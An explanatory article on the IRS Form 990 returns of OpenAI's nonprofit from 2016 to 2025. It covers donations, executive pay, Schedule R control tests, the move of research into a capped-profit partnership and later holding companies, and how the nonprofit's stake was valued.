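# OpenAI's nonprofit and its IRS Form 990 filings, 2016 to 2025

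## What a Form 990 shows, and OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2018

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as OpenAI Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation. It obtained tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities whose donors can deduct their gifts. The nonprofit later moved its research into companies it controlled, and on 28 October 2025 it changed its name to OpenAI Foundation. It remains the same legal entity and files a public return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year.

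For 2022, the year in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the nonprofit reported revenue of $44,485. For 2025 it valued its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion. The New York Times obtained the 2025 filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes from the Times report. The gap comes partly from a change in what the nonprofit owned, and partly from the form and the rules on how a charity reports companies that it controls but doesn't fully own.

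### Who files, when, and where the copies are

Most tax-exempt organizations must file some version of Form 990 every year. According to *Openai Inc*, the charity's page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, an organization with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can use a shorter form, the 990-EZ, and one that takes in less than $50,000 can send an electronic postcard. Private foundations file a separate form, the 990-PF. OpenAI has filed the full Form 990 as a public charity.

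The return is due on the fifteenth day of the fifth month after the filer's year ends, or 15 May for a charity that uses the calendar year. A filer that submits Form 8868 by then automatically gets six more months. OpenAI has used the whole extension at least twice. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page that presents the IRS's electronic data, says that Chris Clark, then chief operating officer, signed the 2018 return on 15 November 2019. An officer signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 17 November 2025, the Monday after a Saturday deadline. The balance sheet in these filings is therefore usually more than ten months old by the time anyone can read it.

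Federal law requires a charity to show its three most recent returns and its application for tax exemption to anyone who asks. The main exception is the names of large contributors, which filers list on Schedule B but a public charity can withhold from the public copy. In the data for OpenAI's 2016 return, as displayed by Siviq, every donor field contains the word "RESTRICTED".

The IRS publishes returns in bulk, as scans and as machine-readable files, and ProPublica's database draws on both. A charity with $25,000 or more in receipts or assets must also send its Form 990 to California's Attorney General, according to the state registration form in papers from OpenAI (2017). OpenAI stated on that form that it first received assets on 7 January 2016, which is consistent with the opening balance of zero in its first return.

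### Revenue, pay and the schedules

A filer uses the main form to report its revenue by source (contributions, fees for services, investment income, rent and so on) and its balance sheet at the start and end of the year. Net assets are assets minus liabilities.

The pay table lists every director and officer, paid or unpaid, along with the filer's key employees and its best-paid other staff. It has separate columns for pay from the filer, pay from related organizations, and benefits and other compensation. Clark's entry for 2016 showed $40,942 from OpenAI and $164,871 from related organizations, so anyone who looked only at what OpenAI paid him would have missed four-fifths of his earnings.

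Schedule I, one of the separate schedules that follow the main form, lists the organizations to which a charity gave more than $5,000. OpenAI made no grants in 2016, 2017 or 2018, so it had nothing to enter there.

Schedule O contains written explanations, which sometimes change how to read the numbers elsewhere in the return. In its Schedule O for 2018, the OpenAI nonprofit described a $20 million gift that a donor had pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. Its audited accounts counted the gift in the year of the pledge, but its tax return counted it in the year of payment.

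### Schedule R and the two tests of control

A filer lists its related organizations on Schedule R, which is the best guide in the returns to OpenAI's corporate structure. The schedule has seven parts, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024).

Part I lists disregarded entities, which are companies that tax law treats as part of their sole owner. The owner includes their income and assets in its own totals and reports in Part I how much came from each. OpenAI listed one, OpenAI GP LLC, on its schedule for 2021. Part II lists related tax-exempt organizations.

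Part III covers related partnerships, including limited liability companies taxed as partnerships, and Part IV covers related corporations and trusts. In both parts, the filer gives its percentage ownership and its share of the other organization's income and year-end assets, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. For a partnership, it must also disclose whether it is a general or managing partner. It does not have to give the other organization's total sales, costs or debts, so a large business can take up a single line that shows only the charity's share.

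Transactions with related organizations go in Part V, which has two lines. On line 1 the filer answers yes or no to a list of dealings such as grants, loans, asset sales and shared employees. On line 2 it gives names and dollar amounts, but only for certain transactions. (Part VI covers unrelated partnerships through which the filer conducts more than 5 percent of its activities, and Part VII is for notes.)

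Which dealings need a dollar figure depends largely on what "control" means, and the IRS has two tests for it.

The broad test decides whether an organization goes on the schedule. A charity controls a corporation if it owns more than half the stock, by votes or by value. It controls a partnership if it owns more than half of the profits or the capital, or if it is one of three or fewer general partners, or one of three or fewer managing partners or members. According to IRS guidance, control through one of these partner or member roles typically exists whatever the level of economic ownership. Control can also be indirect, so a charity that controls the general partner also controls the partnership.

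The narrower test, in section 512(b)(13) of the tax code, depends only on ownership. A charity controls a corporation if it owns more than 50 percent of the stock, and a partnership if it owns more than 50 percent of the profits or capital. Congress wrote the test to tax some of the interest, rent, royalties and annuities that a charity receives from a company it controls in this sense, so the IRS asks for the amounts. A charity that deals with such a company completes line 2 of Part V. For a taxable partnership that meets only the broad test, the charity only has to answer the yes-or-no questions on line 1.

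In an example from the IRS instructions, a charity owns 80 percent of a company that holds 60 percent of the profits of a limited partnership. The charity's indirect share is 80 percent of 60 percent, or 48 percent, so the partnership stays off the schedule. If the company is also one of the partnership's three general partners, the partnership becomes a related organization and belongs in Part III, even though the charity's share is still 48 percent. It would still fail the section 512(b)(13) test. The same would be true with a smaller share, and a charity could in principle run a partnership in which it had almost no present economic interest.

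### The years when the nonprofit was the laboratory

Little of this mattered from 2016 to 2018, when the nonprofit itself employed the researchers and paid for their computers. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI told the IRS that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit entities or help develop commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Its early returns look like those of a fast-growing research institute. Contributions made up more than 99 percent of revenue in each of the three years.

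| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Pay and benefits (within expenses) | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,807,074 | $11,237,676 | $7,056,443 | $2,569,398 |
| 2017 | $33,228,665 | $28,668,228 | $15,775,142 | $7,129,835 |
| 2018 | $49,968,631 | $51,549,009 | $15,406,921 | $2,172,385 |

OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, and pay and benefits made up 63 percent of its spending. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the research director, received $1.9 million (a $900,000 salary and a $1 million bonus). With benefits, his pay was more than a quarter of the total pay bill. The researcher Ian Goodfellow received $808,243, including a $600,000 bonus. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, received $175,000. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both co-founders, served on the board without pay.

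Sutskever's pay from OpenAI fell to $748,908 in 2017 and to $175,000 in 2018, when it was the same as Brockman's. John Schulman, a senior researcher, was the best-paid person that year, at $541,667. Total pay fell slightly between 2017 and 2018.

OpenAI's spending on cloud computing grew thirteenfold, from $2.3 million in 2016 to $30.6 million in 2018. In 2018 it made up 59 percent of all spending, about twice what OpenAI spent on its 113 employees. OpenAI's list of achievements for that year included training a robot hand to manipulate objects and building a system that beat a team of very strong players at the video game Dota 2.

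The 2018 finances were weaker than the table suggests. The nonprofit reported a deficit of only $1.6 million, but its revenue included $20 million that a donor had pledged the year before. The audited accounts exclude that gift from 2018 revenue, which leaves revenue of just under $30 million and a deficit of $21.6 million. OpenAI ended the year with $25.9 million in total assets, including $18.9 million in its main cash accounts. It had $23.8 million in liabilities, including $15.3 million in deferred revenue, which is money received but not yet counted as income. Its net assets of $2.2 million would have covered about fifteen days of spending at that year's rate.

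The 2018 return also contains an early sign of the reorganization. OpenAI reported that it owned a disregarded entity, after reporting for 2016 that it did not.

### Counting the donations

OpenAI's returns give its total contributions but don't name the donors, though a reader can sometimes infer who one was from other entries. For 2016, OpenAI reported on the schedule for loans to and from insiders that Altman had lent it $3,750,000 for operations. It also reported $34,637 of interest expense and a noncash contribution of $3,784,637, which it valued at "Loan Balance". The principal and interest add up exactly to the contribution, so Altman almost certainly forgave the loan and OpenAI recorded it as a gift.

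Subtracting the loan balance from the year's contributions leaves exactly $10,000,000. On Schedule A, where a charity shows it has broad public support, it must exclude the part of each donor's giving that exceeds 2 percent of total support, unless the donor is a government body or another publicly supported charity. In 2016, 2 percent was about $275,694. OpenAI excluded $3,508,943, which is the loan balance minus that allowance, and excluded none of the other $10 million. Either at least 37 smaller donors happened to give exactly $10 million in total, or the money came through another charity, such as the sponsor of a donor-advised fund. Judging from the arithmetic, I think the second is much more likely.

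 A donor who gives through such a fund leaves no personal trace in the recipient's filings.

OpenAI reported contributions of $13,784,637 for 2016, $33,228,555 for 2017, $49,917,797 for 2018 and $33,580,000 for 2019, a total of $130,510,989. The late pledge does not distort this total, because the tax returns count it only once, in 2018.

That is about 13 percent of the $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI announced at its launch in 2015. In a 2024 post responding to a lawsuit from Musk, OpenAI wrote that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and that Musk urged a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". The nonprofit raised more than the original plan. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which is consistent with the returns.

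Musk's own figure has changed. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million, as Fortune (2023) reported, and a week later he called it "the first $100 million". The returns rule that out, at least for gifts that OpenAI reported as contributions. All donors together had given $96.9 million by the end of 2018, including Altman's forgiven loan. At the end of 2017, less than two months before Musk left the board, the total was $47.0 million.

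Musk then told CNBC that the number was "on the order of $50 million". The news site TechCrunch checked federal and state filings and could trace only $15 million to him, according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune. The $15 million is better read as a minimum than as an estimate, because a donor's name can easily be missing from the record.

The question came up again in April 2026, when Musk's suit reached trial in Oakland. He testified that he had been "a fool" to put money into OpenAI, Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him on whether he had backed away from his financial commitment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). In the trial coverage in techyes' *I did say that i would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), Musk conceded that he had spoken of giving up to $1 billion and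 put his gifts "in monetary terms" at $38 million. He said that he had also contributed his reputation and the company's name, but Form 990 counts neither as a contribution. If $38 million is right and all of it falls within the four years, everyone else gave about $92.5 million, which agrees with OpenAI's "more than $90M".

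## The returns for 2019 to 2021: the work moves to a partnership

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which would raise money from investors and employ most of the staff. It was a limited partnership, a form of business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share in the profits without managing the business. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned. Investors and employees were limited partners. The partnership's terms capped the total they could receive, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

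OpenAI said in its announcement that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts. Investors and employees also signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, ahead of their financial returns.

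### Early signs in the return for 2018

OpenAI's 2018 return covers the year before the announcement, but OpenAI signed it eight months after the announcement. OpenAI reported a disregarded entity and at least one related organization on that return, according to the data on Siviq.

The disregarded entity was very probably OpenAI GP LLC, the only one OpenAI listed for 2020 and 2021. The mention of a related organization is weaker evidence that the partnership already existed, because OpenAI had reported pay from related organizations as early as 2016.

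If the partnership existed by December 2018, the nonprofit had apparently put nothing into it. On its 2018 return, OpenAI answered no to whether it had invested in, contributed assets to or taken part in a joint venture with a taxable entity that year. The nonprofit paid $368,000 to the law firm Goodwin Procter and $180,000 to Adler & Colvin, a San Francisco firm that specializes in nonprofit law. Some of that may have been for planning the new structure, but the return describes both payments only as "Legal".

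### The accounts for 2019

Sutskever and Brockman probably changed employers around the start of March 2019. According to ProPublica, the nonprofit paid each of them $29,167 that year, which is two months' pay at their 2018 rate of $175,000 a year. Related organizations paid them the rest. By 2020 the nonprofit paid neither of them, and its headcount had fallen from 113 in 2018 to 11.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
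|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $33,580,000 | $2,661,461 | $3,066 |
| Rent | $1,000,000 | $515,000 | $0 |
| Investment income | $0 | $96,633 | $8,662 |
| Asset sales | $0 | $208,690 | $0 |
| Other revenue | −$2,647,271 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total revenue** | $31,932,729 | $3,481,784 | $11,728 |
| **Expenses** | $3,332,917 | $12,990,543 | $1,389,564 |
| Liabilities at year end | $267,941 | $113,129 | $90,761 |
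| Net assets at year end | $30,772,197 | $21,263,438 | $19,885,602 |

Expenses fell by 94 percent in 2019, from $51.5 million to $3.3 million. That is too low even for a laboratory that closed at the end of February. Two months of cloud computing at the 2018 rate would have cost $5.1 million, but the nonprofit spent only $2.6 million on everything other than pay and grants. Either the partnership began paying for computing before it took over the payroll, or it reimbursed the nonprofit.

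Repayment would also explain why the nonprofit reported "other salaries and wages" of minus $1,264,221. Five employees who were not officers received $891,907 from the nonprofit that year, so it must have subtracted at least $2.1 million from that line. In 2020, five such employees received $790,603, more than twice the $363,861 that the nonprofit reported as other salaries and wages. OpenAI reported that the partnership had reimbursed it for shared employees in 2020, but no reimbursement appears in its revenue, so the nonprofit evidently subtracted these payments from its expenses.

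The 2019 wage line could have gone below zero if OpenAI subtracted the whole reimbursement there, including the part for benefits and payroll taxes. Total pay and benefits for the year were still positive, at $615,645.

The "other revenue" of minus $2,647,271 is harder to explain. It could be a loss on assets that the nonprofit gave up, or its share of the partnership's early losses. A share of losses fits poorly with 2020, when the partnership was still building up its research and the nonprofit reported no such loss. A loss on assets fits the balance sheet somewhat better. Net assets rose by exactly the year's surplus, with no separate adjustment, so any loss on the transfer must be included in revenue or expenses.

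The balance sheet also gives some idea of what moved. The book value of property and equipment fell from $1,597,982 to $159,048 during 2019. At the end of 2018, most of it was equipment ($1.1 million). Two years later, the nonprofit had $2,347 of equipment, and nearly all its remaining property was improvements to rented space. Accounts receivable of $1.5 million and intangible assets of $31,495 also disappeared from the balance sheet in 2019. These are accounting values, usually cost less depreciation, and are a poor guide to what the research or the team was worth to an investor.

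Liabilities fell by $23.5 million. The largest item at the end of 2018 was $15,339,251 of deferred revenue, and a year later the nonprofit had none. It seems more likely that the nonprofit repaid this money or passed the obligation to the partnership than that it counted the money as contributions in 2019. Contributions that year totaled an even $33,580,000, so the other gifts would have had to come to exactly $18,240,749, which would be an odd coincidence. Some of the deferred revenue may have been an advance from people who planned to invest.

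The nonprofit held $28.8 million in cash at the end of 2019, up from $19.2 million, and it no longer had to pay for a laboratory.

### What Schedule R lists

OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the Schedule R for 2021, lists the same three related companies that OpenAI reported for 2020. An organization normally keeps its employer identification number (EIN) when its name changes, so EINs are the safest way to follow these companies through later returns.

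| Entity | EIN | Part of Schedule R | Direct controlling entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Inc. (the nonprofit) | 81-0861541 | The filer | |
| OpenAI GP LLC | None given | I, disregarded entities | OpenAI Inc. |
| OpenAI LP | 83-1960637 | III, partnerships | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI LLC | 85-3082781 | IV, corporations and trusts | OpenAI LP |

OpenAI LLC was a limited liability company taxed as a corporation. The primary activity of all three companies was "Research and Technology".

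In both years, the nonprofit left blank the columns for its share of OpenAI LP's income, its share of the partnership's year-end assets and its percentage ownership. It also reported no investment in the partnership on its 2020 balance sheet. Its main economic right was to profits above the caps, which the partnership might never earn.

OpenAI reported for 2020 that it had no controlled entity under section 512(b)(13), which defines control by ownership. If that was correct, the missing percentage has a limit, because the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of the partnership's profits or capital. Its control would then have come from its role as general partner.

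Because of the same answer, OpenAI probably didn't have to report dollar amounts for its dealings with the partnership, but it reported them for both years.

| Dealing with OpenAI LP | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of assets to the partnership | $208,690 | None |
| Shared facilities and other assets | $3,195,448 | $3,593,788 |
| Shared employees | $691,685 | $211,009 |
| Reimbursement from the partnership | $3,887,133 | $228,827 |

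OpenAI answered no to every other kind of dealing in both years, including loans, dividends and capital contributions in either direction.

The partnership paid the nonprofit about $4.1 million in 2020, including the asset purchase. That total counts shared facilities and shared employees only once. Together they come to $3,887,133, exactly the amount on the reimbursement line, so that line repeats the same money.

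In 2021 the reimbursement covered only 6 percent of the two shared items. The nonprofit's total expenses were $1.4 million, so it can't have spent $3.6 million on office space for the partnership without getting most of it back. The partnership may have begun paying the landlord directly while the nonprofit still reported a market value for the shared space.

### Rent, asset sales and a $10 million grant

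The nonprofit received $515,000 in rent for real estate in 2020. It owned no land or buildings, so it must have sublet space that it rented. The tenant seems to have been an outsider, because OpenAI reported that it had not leased facilities to a related organization, though that answer could be wrong. The same tenant may have paid the $1 million in 2019, but the returns don't name a tenant for either year.

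The partnership bought the assets that the nonprofit sold for $208,690. The nonprofit reported the whole price as a gain. Its property and equipment fell by $29,909 during 2020, exactly the year's depreciation, so whatever it sold had no value on its books. It may have sold fully depreciated computers, or something it had never recorded as an asset, such as software.

Most of the $13 million in expenses for 2020 was a $10 million grant to UBI Charitable, an organization in Oakland, California. UBI stands for universal basic income. Another $250,005 went to groups that included the ACLU Foundation, Black Girls Code and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. The nonprofit had a deficit of $9.5 million, but would have had a surplus of about $491,000 without the UBI grant.

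OpenAI listed GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the music generator Jukebox, and other research among its program accomplishments for the same year. It credited these to the nonprofit "through its control of OpenAI, L.P." Apart from grants, the nonprofit spent only $614,861 on programs, none of it on wages. Cloud computing accounted for $51,337 of that, down from $30.6 million in 2018, and the amount exactly matched the value of a donation of computing services.

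The nonprofit's revenue fell to $11,728 in 2021 because it no longer had donors, a tenant or asset sales. Three-quarters of that revenue was investment income, equal to about 0.04 percent of the nonprofit's $20 million in assets. The collapse in donations did not immediately threaten its status as a public charity, because the main test requires a third of support over five years to come from the public. OpenAI reported 69.1 percent public support for 2020, and 98 percent of the contributions in that calculation dated from 2019 or earlier.

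### The question about joint ventures

Charities must report on Form 990 whether they took part in a joint venture with a taxable entity and, if so, whether they followed a written policy for evaluating such ventures and protecting their tax exemption. For 2020 OpenAI reported that it had taken part in one and had not followed such a policy. In an application to the IRS four years earlier, it had said that it had no plans for such ventures. It also wrote there, as quoted by The Himalayan Times, that it "intends to make its research freely available to the public". By 2020 it was reporting a private test of a service that let approved developers build GPT-3 into their apps.

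The IRS asks because a charity can't let its earnings go to insiders, and can benefit other private parties only incidentally. A partnership with investors makes both rules harder to follow, because the charity may supply the valuable assets while its partners expect to profit from the business.

A 1998 IRS ruling on hospitals uses two examples to show when a charity can keep its tax exemption after forming a joint venture with a company. In the first, the charity chose most of the venture's board, the governing documents put charitable purposes ahead of profit, and the charity kept its exemption. The charity in the second example lost its exemption. It had the same number of board seats as the company, and the documents did not require the venture to put charitable purposes first.

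OpenAI explained its answer in Schedule O. It had no written policy but "took extensive steps to safeguard its exempt status", and it listed four:

- It kept control of the partnership through the general partner.
- The partnership agreement had to put exempt purposes ahead of maximizing profits for the other participants.
- The partnership could not engage in activities that would jeopardize the exemption.
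- Contracts with the nonprofit had to be at arm's length (on terms that unrelated parties would accept) or better for the nonprofit.

These repeat, nearly word for word, the examples of safeguards in the IRS's instructions for the form. They show that OpenAI had the right legal standard in mind, but they reveal little about how the partnership agreement worked.

OpenAI also began the 2020 statement by saying that the nonprofit "contributed assets" to the partnership, but reported no capital contribution on that year's Schedule R. The sentence may refer to the 2019 transfer. OpenAI left that sentence out of the 2021 statement and otherwise repeated the explanation almost unchanged.

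The first two safeguards were strong on paper. Not For Private Gain, an open letter from critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, argued that this kind of structure made all commercial interests subordinate to the mission, and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce it. In practice, the safeguards depended on the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI counted four of its eight directors as independent in 2020, down from six of eight in 2018. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all drew pay from related organizations, and the nonprofit itself paid Shivon Zilis $200,000. The rule against voting with a stake covered financial stakes in the partnership, not salaries.

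The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) asked California's attorney general to investigate whether to seek the nonprofit's dissolution. It argued that for-profit interests had overtaken the charity, which would mean the nonprofit's control had failed as a safeguard.

The arm's-length rule is the most relevant to whether the charity's assets ended up serving private investors, but the returns offer little evidence of whether OpenAI followed it. OpenAI reported using fair market value for the 2020 asset sale and the shared costs. The larger transfer came in 2019, when the partnership took over a working laboratory that donors had spent about $91 million building. The returns give no market value for the research, software and staff that moved, or for the right to future profits that the nonprofit received.

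## The returns for 2022 and 2023: a small parent of a large company

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A year later the nonprofit controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the world, but its own accounts still showed a small charity with two employees.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,611 | $5,023,159 |
| Investment income | $42,874 | $340,089 |
| **Total revenue** | $44,485 | $5,363,248 |
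| Grants | $363,333 | $2,641,712 |
| Pay and benefits | $129,205 | $0 |
| Other expenses | $801,611 | $225,134 |
| **Total expenses** | $1,294,149 | $2,866,846 |
| Total assets | $18,795,584 | $22,678,253 |
| Liabilities | $159,646 | $1,545,913 |
| Net assets | $18,635,938 | $21,132,340 |

The company was much bigger than the nonprofit, though its sales in 2022 were modest. Fortune reported in January 2023 that OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that OpenAI was discussing a share sale at a valuation of $29 billion. By the end of 2023 the company's revenue was running at more than $1.6 billion a year, according to The Information, and in February 2024 The New York Times reported a share sale that valued it at $80 billion or more. The nonprofit's total assets at the end of 2023 were about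 0.03 percent of $80 billion.

In 2022 the nonprofit paid its expenses from savings. It reported two grants: $333,333 to Duke University and $30,000 to NYX Arts, a San Francisco company, for "Community Engagement on AI Impact". Its largest expense was $421,900, apparently for office space, though it had only two employees.

Grants grew sevenfold in 2023. OpenAI gave $395,000 to New York University for work on ethics and journalism, $333,333 each to Duke and the Center for AI Safety, and $250,000 to Operation Hope for research on AI and economic opportunity. Several grants of around $100,000 paid for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow.

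The 2023 return reports zero for pay, but its pay table shows $50,000 from the nonprofit to Chris Clark, its secretary and treasurer, and $3,720 to Emmett Shear, who was chief executive from 19 to 29 November. OpenAI explained that a related organization had paid or reimbursed its officers. It also reported $62,675 for shared employees, which is probably the pay of these two people plus benefits and payroll taxes.

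### The $5 million gift

OpenAI's 2023 return doesn't identify who gave the $5,023,159, because the public copy again leaves out donors' names and amounts.

OpenAI reported the money as ordinary contributions and left blank the lines for government grants and gifts from related organizations. It also reported on Schedule R that no related organization had made it a gift, grant or capital contribution. If these entries are right, the money didn't come from OpenAI's own companies.

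In the public support test on its 2023 return, OpenAI excluded nothing above the 2 percent allowance for each private donor, which was about $835,545. Either at least seven private donors shared the gift, or most of it came through another public charity, or OpenAI filled in the line wrongly. A gift through another charity would fit the pattern of 2016. On the 2022 return, OpenAI had excluded $39.8 million. Its public support rose from 53.64 percent on that return to 98.78 percent on the 2023 return.

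That jump could have an innocent explanation. The five-year window moved forward, so the $49.9 million in contributions from 2018 dropped out. If all the large private gifts in the 2022 calculation were made in 2018, they would have dropped out too. This explanation also requires nearly all of the $33.6 million from 2019 to have come from public charities or from donors below the limit.

### The new holding companies

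On its 2022 return, OpenAI still listed OpenAI LP, the partnership that had taken over the laboratory in 2019, as the main business. It also listed Aestas L.P. for the first time. On its 2023 return, it replaced OpenAI LP with three new names.

| Company on the 2023 return | EIN | Earlier entry | Probable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Holdings LLC | 92-3295946 | None | Held the interests of the nonprofit, investors and employees |
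| OAI Corporation | 92-3295448 | None | Taxable corporation between OpenAI Holdings and the business |
| OpenAI Global LLC | 92-3266370 | None | Ran the business, with Microsoft as part owner |
| Aestas LLC | 83-1969811 | Aestas L.P. (2022) | Held interests for investors and employees |
| OpenAI LLC | 85-3082781 | OpenAI LLC (since 2020) | Sold products such as ChatGPT |

OpenAI gave the same description, "Research and Technology", for all five entities, so information about their roles has to come from other sources. The New York Times described the ownership in the copyright complaint it filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. According to the complaint, Microsoft had a minority stake in OpenAI Global, and OpenAI had the majority stake through OAI Corporation, whose only owner was OpenAI Holdings. OpenAI Holdings had two members, the nonprofit and Aestas LLC, so investors and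 employees probably held their interests through Aestas.

Aestas LLC has the same EIN as Aestas L.P., so it is the same entity in a new legal form. That EIN is also close to OpenAI LP's (83-1960637), which suggests the two partnerships registered with the IRS at about the same time. If so, Aestas existed for several years before OpenAI listed it.

Schedule R lists the operating company as "OpenAI Global LLC & Disregarded SMLLC". An SMLLC is a limited liability company with a single owner. The unnamed SMLLC is very likely OpenAI OpCo LLC, the new name of OpenAI LP. So OpenAI LP didn't necessarily close. It would no longer need its own line once OpenAI Global owned all of it.

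The most informative addition is OAI Corporation. Tax law treats the partners in a partnership as carrying on its business, even if they do none of the work. A charity that is a partner may therefore owe tax on its share of the profits, and the IRS may consider the partnership's activities when deciding whether the charity still qualifies for its exemption. The law treats a corporation as separate from its owners. The corporation pays its own tax, and a charity can usually receive its dividends tax-free.

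OpenAI's explanation of how it protected its tax exemption changed in the same year. In the return for 2022, it said it had prevented the partnership from engaging in activities that would jeopardize the exemption. In the return for 2023, it instead described a structure that kept the subsidiaries' activities from passing through to the nonprofit. OAI Corporation was almost certainly the main part of that structure. The new safeguard separates the charity from the business for tax purposes but, unlike the old one, does not limit what the business does.

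The 2023 return has some apparent mistakes. OpenAI said it had followed a written policy on joint ventures, then explained in Schedule O that it had no such policy. It reported California as the legal home of all the companies, although it had listed Aestas in Delaware a year earlier. The original cost of its improvements to rented space exactly doubled, from $178,180 to $356,360, and so did the cost of its "other" property, which suggests that somebody entered both twice. These mistakes don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on any single entry.

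### Why the business left almost no trace

A Form 990 covers the filer and its disregarded entities. The nonprofit's only disregarded entity was OpenAI GP LLC, for which it reported no income or assets in 2022. Customers paid for ChatGPT and other products through companies that the form does not cover. Those companies file their own tax returns, which are confidential.

Financial accounts, by contrast, generally combine a parent company's revenue, assets and debts with those of the businesses it controls. OpenAI reported for 2023 that the nonprofit was not audited separately but was included in consolidated audited accounts. These probably covered the operating companies too, and so would have given a fuller picture of OpenAI's finances than the nonprofit's return. The IRS requires charities that run hospitals to attach their audited accounts to Form 990, but OpenAI did not have to.

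The nonprofit could still have reported income from the business, either as a share of a partnership's profit or loss or as a dividend from a corporation. OpenAI reported that it had received no dividends in 2023.

In the notes to Schedule R of its 2023 return, OpenAI said the nonprofit had "a small investment interest" in the capped-profit companies in exchange for the assets it first contributed, and was entitled to all profits above the caps. The nonprofit "was not allocated any income or loss in 2023." The 2024 filing, which includes OpenAI Foundation's *Grants and Other Assistance to Organizations, Governments and Individuals*, repeats this explanation almost word for word.

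OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who contributed $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. The nonprofit's residual interest would pay only after all investors and employees had reached their caps, and the company was losing money and far from that point. Partnerships often allocate early losses to the partners who supplied the capital, which would explain why the nonprofit had no share of the losses either.

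The nonprofit did have dealings with the business, and some were much larger than its reported revenue.

| Dealing with the operating company | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of facilities or other assets to it | $3,752,097 | $2,426,005 |
| Shared facilities | $421,900 | None |
| Shared employees | None | $62,675 |
| Reimbursement from it | $4,113,078 | $535,966 |

The lease in 2022 was worth 84 times the nonprofit's total revenue, but the nonprofit reported no gross rent in 2022 or 2023. It seems to have treated itself as a tenant passing on its costs, and to have subtracted the company's payments from its own expenses. Reporting the rent separately would have raised gross receipts for 2022, a figure on the first page of the return, from $44,485 to about $3.8 million. It might not have raised total revenue, which includes rent only after subtracting the landlord's costs.

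The only direct sign of the business on the nonprofit's balance sheet is the amount an affiliate owed it, which was $1,080,403 at the end of 2022 and $1,608,998 a year later. Nearly all of the nonprofit's other assets were cash.

### Control without ownership

OpenAI reported that the nonprofit, through OpenAI GP LLC, was a general or managing partner of OpenAI Holdings, OpenAI Global and Aestas. That role met the IRS's broad test of control, regardless of the size of the nonprofit's financial interest. OAI Corporation also counted as controlled because the nonprofit controlled its owner, OpenAI Holdings.

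The nonprofit's board used this control on 17 November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive of the whole organization. He returned within days. OpenAI dated the removal 19 November on its Form 990. The board had nine voting members at the end of 2022 and three at the end of 2023.

For 2023, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had no controlled entity under section 512(b)(13), the narrower test, which is based on majority ownership. A small investment interest in OpenAI Holdings would not meet that test. Neither would the nonprofit's indirect share of OAI Corporation, because the test traces ownership through the holding company. Whether OpenAI LLC met the test is less clear. OpenAI listed OpenAI GP LLC as that company's direct controlling entity, so reporting no controlled entity makes sense only if OpenAI GP managed OpenAI LLC without owning most of it.

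The residual interest makes the profits test harder to apply. Apart from its small investment interest, the nonprofit had no right to profits below the caps, but it had a right to all profits above them. The residual interest gave it no share of 2023 profits, but it might eventually have had the largest share of the enormous profits that OpenAI told investors were possible. OpenAI's answer is reasonable if the test uses current profits, or what each owner would get if the business were sold immediately for an amount below the caps, but it does little to show who stood to gain if the company succeeded on the scale it hoped for.

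### Was the value really zero?

OpenAI wrote on its 2022 return that the nonprofit held a limited partnership interest in OpenAI LP, and reported the nonprofit's share of the partnership's income and assets as zero. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 balance sheet had an entry for the investment.

The IRS doesn't appear to have required a value of zero. Schedule D, where charities list large investments, lets a filer state whether it valued each one at cost or at year-end market value. Valuing the nonprofit's interest at cost would produce a very low number. The nonprofit acquired that interest by contributing assets in 2019, and accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense, so a laboratory's most important work may have no book value. A charity that values an investment at cost has no reason to raise the figure when the business becomes more valuable.

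One problem with this explanation is that the nonprofit's equipment had some book value, so the cost of the interest should have been a little above zero, unless OpenAI wrote it off or set early losses against it. Either way, the amount would have been small. OpenAI was probably permitted to report zero, or close to it, by valuing the interest at cost, and it could probably have chosen market value instead.

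Market value would have been hard to estimate. The nonprofit's right resembled an option that pays only if a company does extremely well. Such a right can be worth a lot even if it would pay nothing in an immediate sale, but its price depends on guesses about profits many years away. There was also no market for the right. The nonprofit could not value its stake from the price investors paid until October 2025, when it exchanged its old rights for ordinary shares.

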